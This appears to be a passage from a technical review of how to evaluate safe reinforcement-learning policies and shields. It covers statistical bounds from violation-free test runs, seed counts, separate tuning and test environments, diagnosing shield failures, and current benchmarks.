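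A policy can perform worse even in a new environment from the same family as the one it was trained in. Kwon and colleagues trained each policy on one simulated patient and tested it on nine others in the same group. Seven of the eight algorithms kept the training patient in range more than 80% of the time on average, but none of the seven did so for the new patients, whose time in range was 8 to 13 percentage points lower. The eighth algorithm did poorly on both. Training on a single patient makes this a severe test, and a more varied training group might have narrowed the gap.

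The kind of shift a method was designed for does not reliably predict which shifts it handles well. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) found this in *RobustRLlib* when they tested algorithms designed for robustness under 273 combinations of disturbances. These algorithms did better than standard ones on average, but both groups deteriorated markedly as the shifts grew.

### What zero violations can prove

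Suppose a policy has a true violation rate of p per episode. If the episodes are independent, the probability of seeing no violations in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Observing no violations in 3,000 episodes bounds the violation rate at about 0.1%. A fleet of delivery robots that completes 1,000 episodes a day could therefore still have about one violation a day.

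Each violation observed raises the number of episodes needed for the same bound.

| Violations observed | Upper 95% bound on the rate | Episodes needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 7,800 |

The designer has to fix the number of episodes in advance, because continuing until the result looks good makes a pass more likely than these figures show. If the designer changes the policy after a violation, the count restarts at zero, because the earlier episodes tested a different policy.

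The record of violations may also be incomplete. If it includes only 80% of them, 3,000 episodes with no recorded violations give an upper bound of 0.125% on the true violation rate.

Episodes that share a cause of failure are not independent. If the designer runs 3,000 episodes on ten tracks and the danger depends on the track, the designer learns much more about those tracks than about others. If ten randomly chosen tracks produce no violations, up to 26% of all tracks could still be dangerous. *Safety Filtering While Training* tested its policies from the same 100 starting states and found no violations. Setting aside the filter's own guarantee, up to 3% of starting states could still lead to one.

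Testing rare situations directly makes better use of a limited number of episodes. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road in 2% of ordinary episodes. If the designer stages 3,000 such episodes and sees no violations, the violation rate in that situation is below 0.1%, so this danger causes violations in fewer than 0.002% of ordinary episodes. The calculation holds only if the 2% figure is correct and the staged episodes are realistic. Staged tests also cover only dangers the designer thought to stage, so the ordinary random test is still necessary.

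### Why five seeds are too few

Running more episodes tests only one trained policy, and testing the training process requires training policies with several random seeds. Each seed gives the network different starting weights and experience, so training can produce a safe policy with one seed and an unsafe one with another. If five seeds all produce safe policies, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of training runs that produce an unsafe policy is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%. Showing with the same confidence that this share is below 5% takes 59 seeds without a failure.

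A designer who will deploy one specific policy can test it on thousands of episodes and needs fewer training seeds. Designers need more seeds if they are making a claim about a training method or will retrain the system regularly.

Even averages are unreliable with few seeds. Tomilin and colleagues trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds each. The 95% confidence interval for the average reward or cost extended about 90% of the average in each direction with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results, so a narrow interval from a few seeds can be misleading.

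### Separate environments for tuning and testing

Choosing the best of several policies selects partly for luck. A policy with a true violation rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 episodes without a violation. If a designer tests 20 such policies, there is a 64% chance that at least one has no violations. Reporting that result as the final test would overstate the policy's safety, just as using the same runs to choose α and measure violations probably made PLPG look safer than it was.

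New random seeds remove this luck, but the designer may also have picked settings that suit a particular set of tracks. The final test therefore needs tracks that were not used in training or tuning. If the designer uses a failure on these tracks to improve the policy, the tracks become tuning data and the next final test needs new ones.

Comparisons between methods also depend on how carefully each method was tuned. On a CRAX task where a robot pushes a block, reducing PPO's limit on policy changes from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of three methods from 25–34 to about 81. All three then beat FOCOPS, which had looked better before the change. Each method, including the baselines, should get the same number of tuning runs.

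### Diagnosing problems

The violation rate shows that something is wrong, and the training logs often show what.

| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Return and true violations rise while the predicate's score stays flat | The policy has found unsafe actions that the predicate rates as safe | Go back to an earlier policy, label the violations and correct the predicate |
| The base policy gives more and more probability to actions that the shield suppresses | Training is cancelling a soft shield, or a hard shield gives the network no reason to avoid those actions | Raise α for a soft shield, or penalise the base policy's proposals for a hard one |
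| The shield still intervenes often late in training | Blocked proposals cost the agent nothing, or the predicate raises false alarms | Review a random sample of blocked actions, then penalise corrections or fix the predicate |
| Violations are low but the agent doesn't do the task | The safety weight is too high, the budget is too tight, or the shield blocks every route | Check that a permitted route exists, then lower the weight or introduce it more slowly |
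| λ swings up and down | λ responds too late to changes in cost | Reduce its step size or use a PID controller |
| Violations are higher with the shield on than off | The predicate or the backup action steers the agent into danger | Replay the interventions that came before each violation |

When true violations rise, the predicate's score (policy safety) helps to identify the cause. If the score falls, the predicate is detecting the violations, and a higher α may help. If it stays flat, the predicate is missing them, and raising α could make things worse because the safety loss favours whatever the predicate rates as safe.

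The designer can detect a base policy that is cancelling its shield by saving a fixed set of states early in training and recording the base and shielded action probabilities in those states after every update. Averages over the states the agent currently visits can be misleading, because those states change as it learns.

Frequent interventions can also make the agent's movements jerky. *Safety Filtering While Training* calls this chattering, which happens when the policy repeatedly chooses actions that would cross a boundary and the filter repeatedly corrects them. In the simulated flights, a measure of how abruptly the motor commands changed fell from 9.4 to 3.0 as the penalty on corrections rose from 0.1 to 100. The heaviest penalty also lowered the return, so a moderate one may be preferable.

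An agent can look safe by ignoring its task, so a useful measure is the share of episodes in which it completes the task without a violation. To avoid crediting inactivity, *SB-TRPO* (2025) highlights a method's safety only if its reward is positive, and its reward only if its probability of safety is at least 50%. In CRAX, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier met the cost limit in 23 of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty but earned the highest reward among safe methods in only two. P3O met the limit in 17 combinations and earned the highest reward among safe methods in eight.

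If the shield is preventing the agent from completing the task, the designer has to find out which assumption is responsible. Georgescu and colleagues note that this is difficult when the assumptions are implicit, so the designer has good reason to write them down when building the predicate.

PID control reduced overshoot in CRAX as intended, but the steadier λ did not guarantee a safer final policy. At the easiest level, PID control led to less excess cost during training than an ordinary multiplier on every task where either went over the limit. Yet its final policies met the limit in only 19 of the 24 combinations, compared with 23 for the ordinary multiplier.

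### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Most current benchmarks give the agent a correct cost signal and test how well it trades cost against reward. Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to OpenAI's Safety Gym, is the most widely used for continuous control. CRAX has similar tasks but runs 25 to 180 times as fast at its peak, so using more seeds takes much less time. For learning from recorded data, *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses DSRL, a set of 38 tasks drawn from Safety-Gymnasium and two other collections.

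*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests robustness with over 60 tasks in which a program can disturb what the agent observes, what it does or how the environment behaves. For testing shields, Pranger and Könighofer provide MiniGridSafe, a collection of grid worlds with slippery tiles and moving opponents.

| Benchmark | What it mainly tests | Errors in the safety information |
|---|---|---|
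| Safety-Gymnasium | Reward under a cost limit | None by default |
| CRAX | The same, at three difficulty levels and optionally from images | None by default |
| DSRL | Learning safe behaviour from recordings | None by default |
| MiniGridSafe | Learning with a shield | None, because the program generates the shield's model from the environment |
| AI Safety Gridworlds | Side effects and incomplete rewards | The visible reward can omit what the designer cares about |
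| Diabetes simulator of Kwon and colleagues | Safety with new patients | Whatever errors the shield's learned predictions contain |
| Robust Gymnasium | Disturbed observations, rewards, actions and dynamics | Random noise on the cost in one experiment |
| RobustRLlib | Robust algorithms under many kinds of shift | Optional shifts in the cost |

None of these benchmarks seems to include a standard test that trains the agent with a deliberately wrong or miscalibrated predicate and scores it on true violations. Robust Gymnasium comes closest, with an experiment that adds zero-mean noise to the cost the agent observes. One algorithm, CRPO, deteriorated quickly, while a related one, PCRPO, held up better.

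Zero-mean noise is a mild test because it largely averages out. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 and is independent at each step, the average error over 1,000 steps is typically about 0.01. The errors from a missing rule don't average out, because they are the same every time. The cost shifts in RobustRLlib might produce errors of this kind, but both robust safe methods in its library target changes in dynamics.

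A designer could build the missing test from MiniGridSafe. In one of its worlds, the agent has to reach a goal without slipping into lava, and it slips with probability 0.1 on certain tiles. Without a shield, the agent earned a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training. The program writes the shield's model as readable code, so the designer could delete a lava tile from the model or lower the slip probability to 0.01. The designer could then build a shield from the altered model and train the agent with it in the original world.

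To test the effect of miscalibration without changing which actions look safest, the designer could add a constant to the log-odds of every safety estimate. Adding 2 raises an estimate of 0.3 to 0.76, so a soft shield would reduce that action's weight by 24% instead of 70%. The designer could then train one policy with the original predicate and another with the altered one, and compare their true violations early and late in training to see whether the policy learns to exploit the error.
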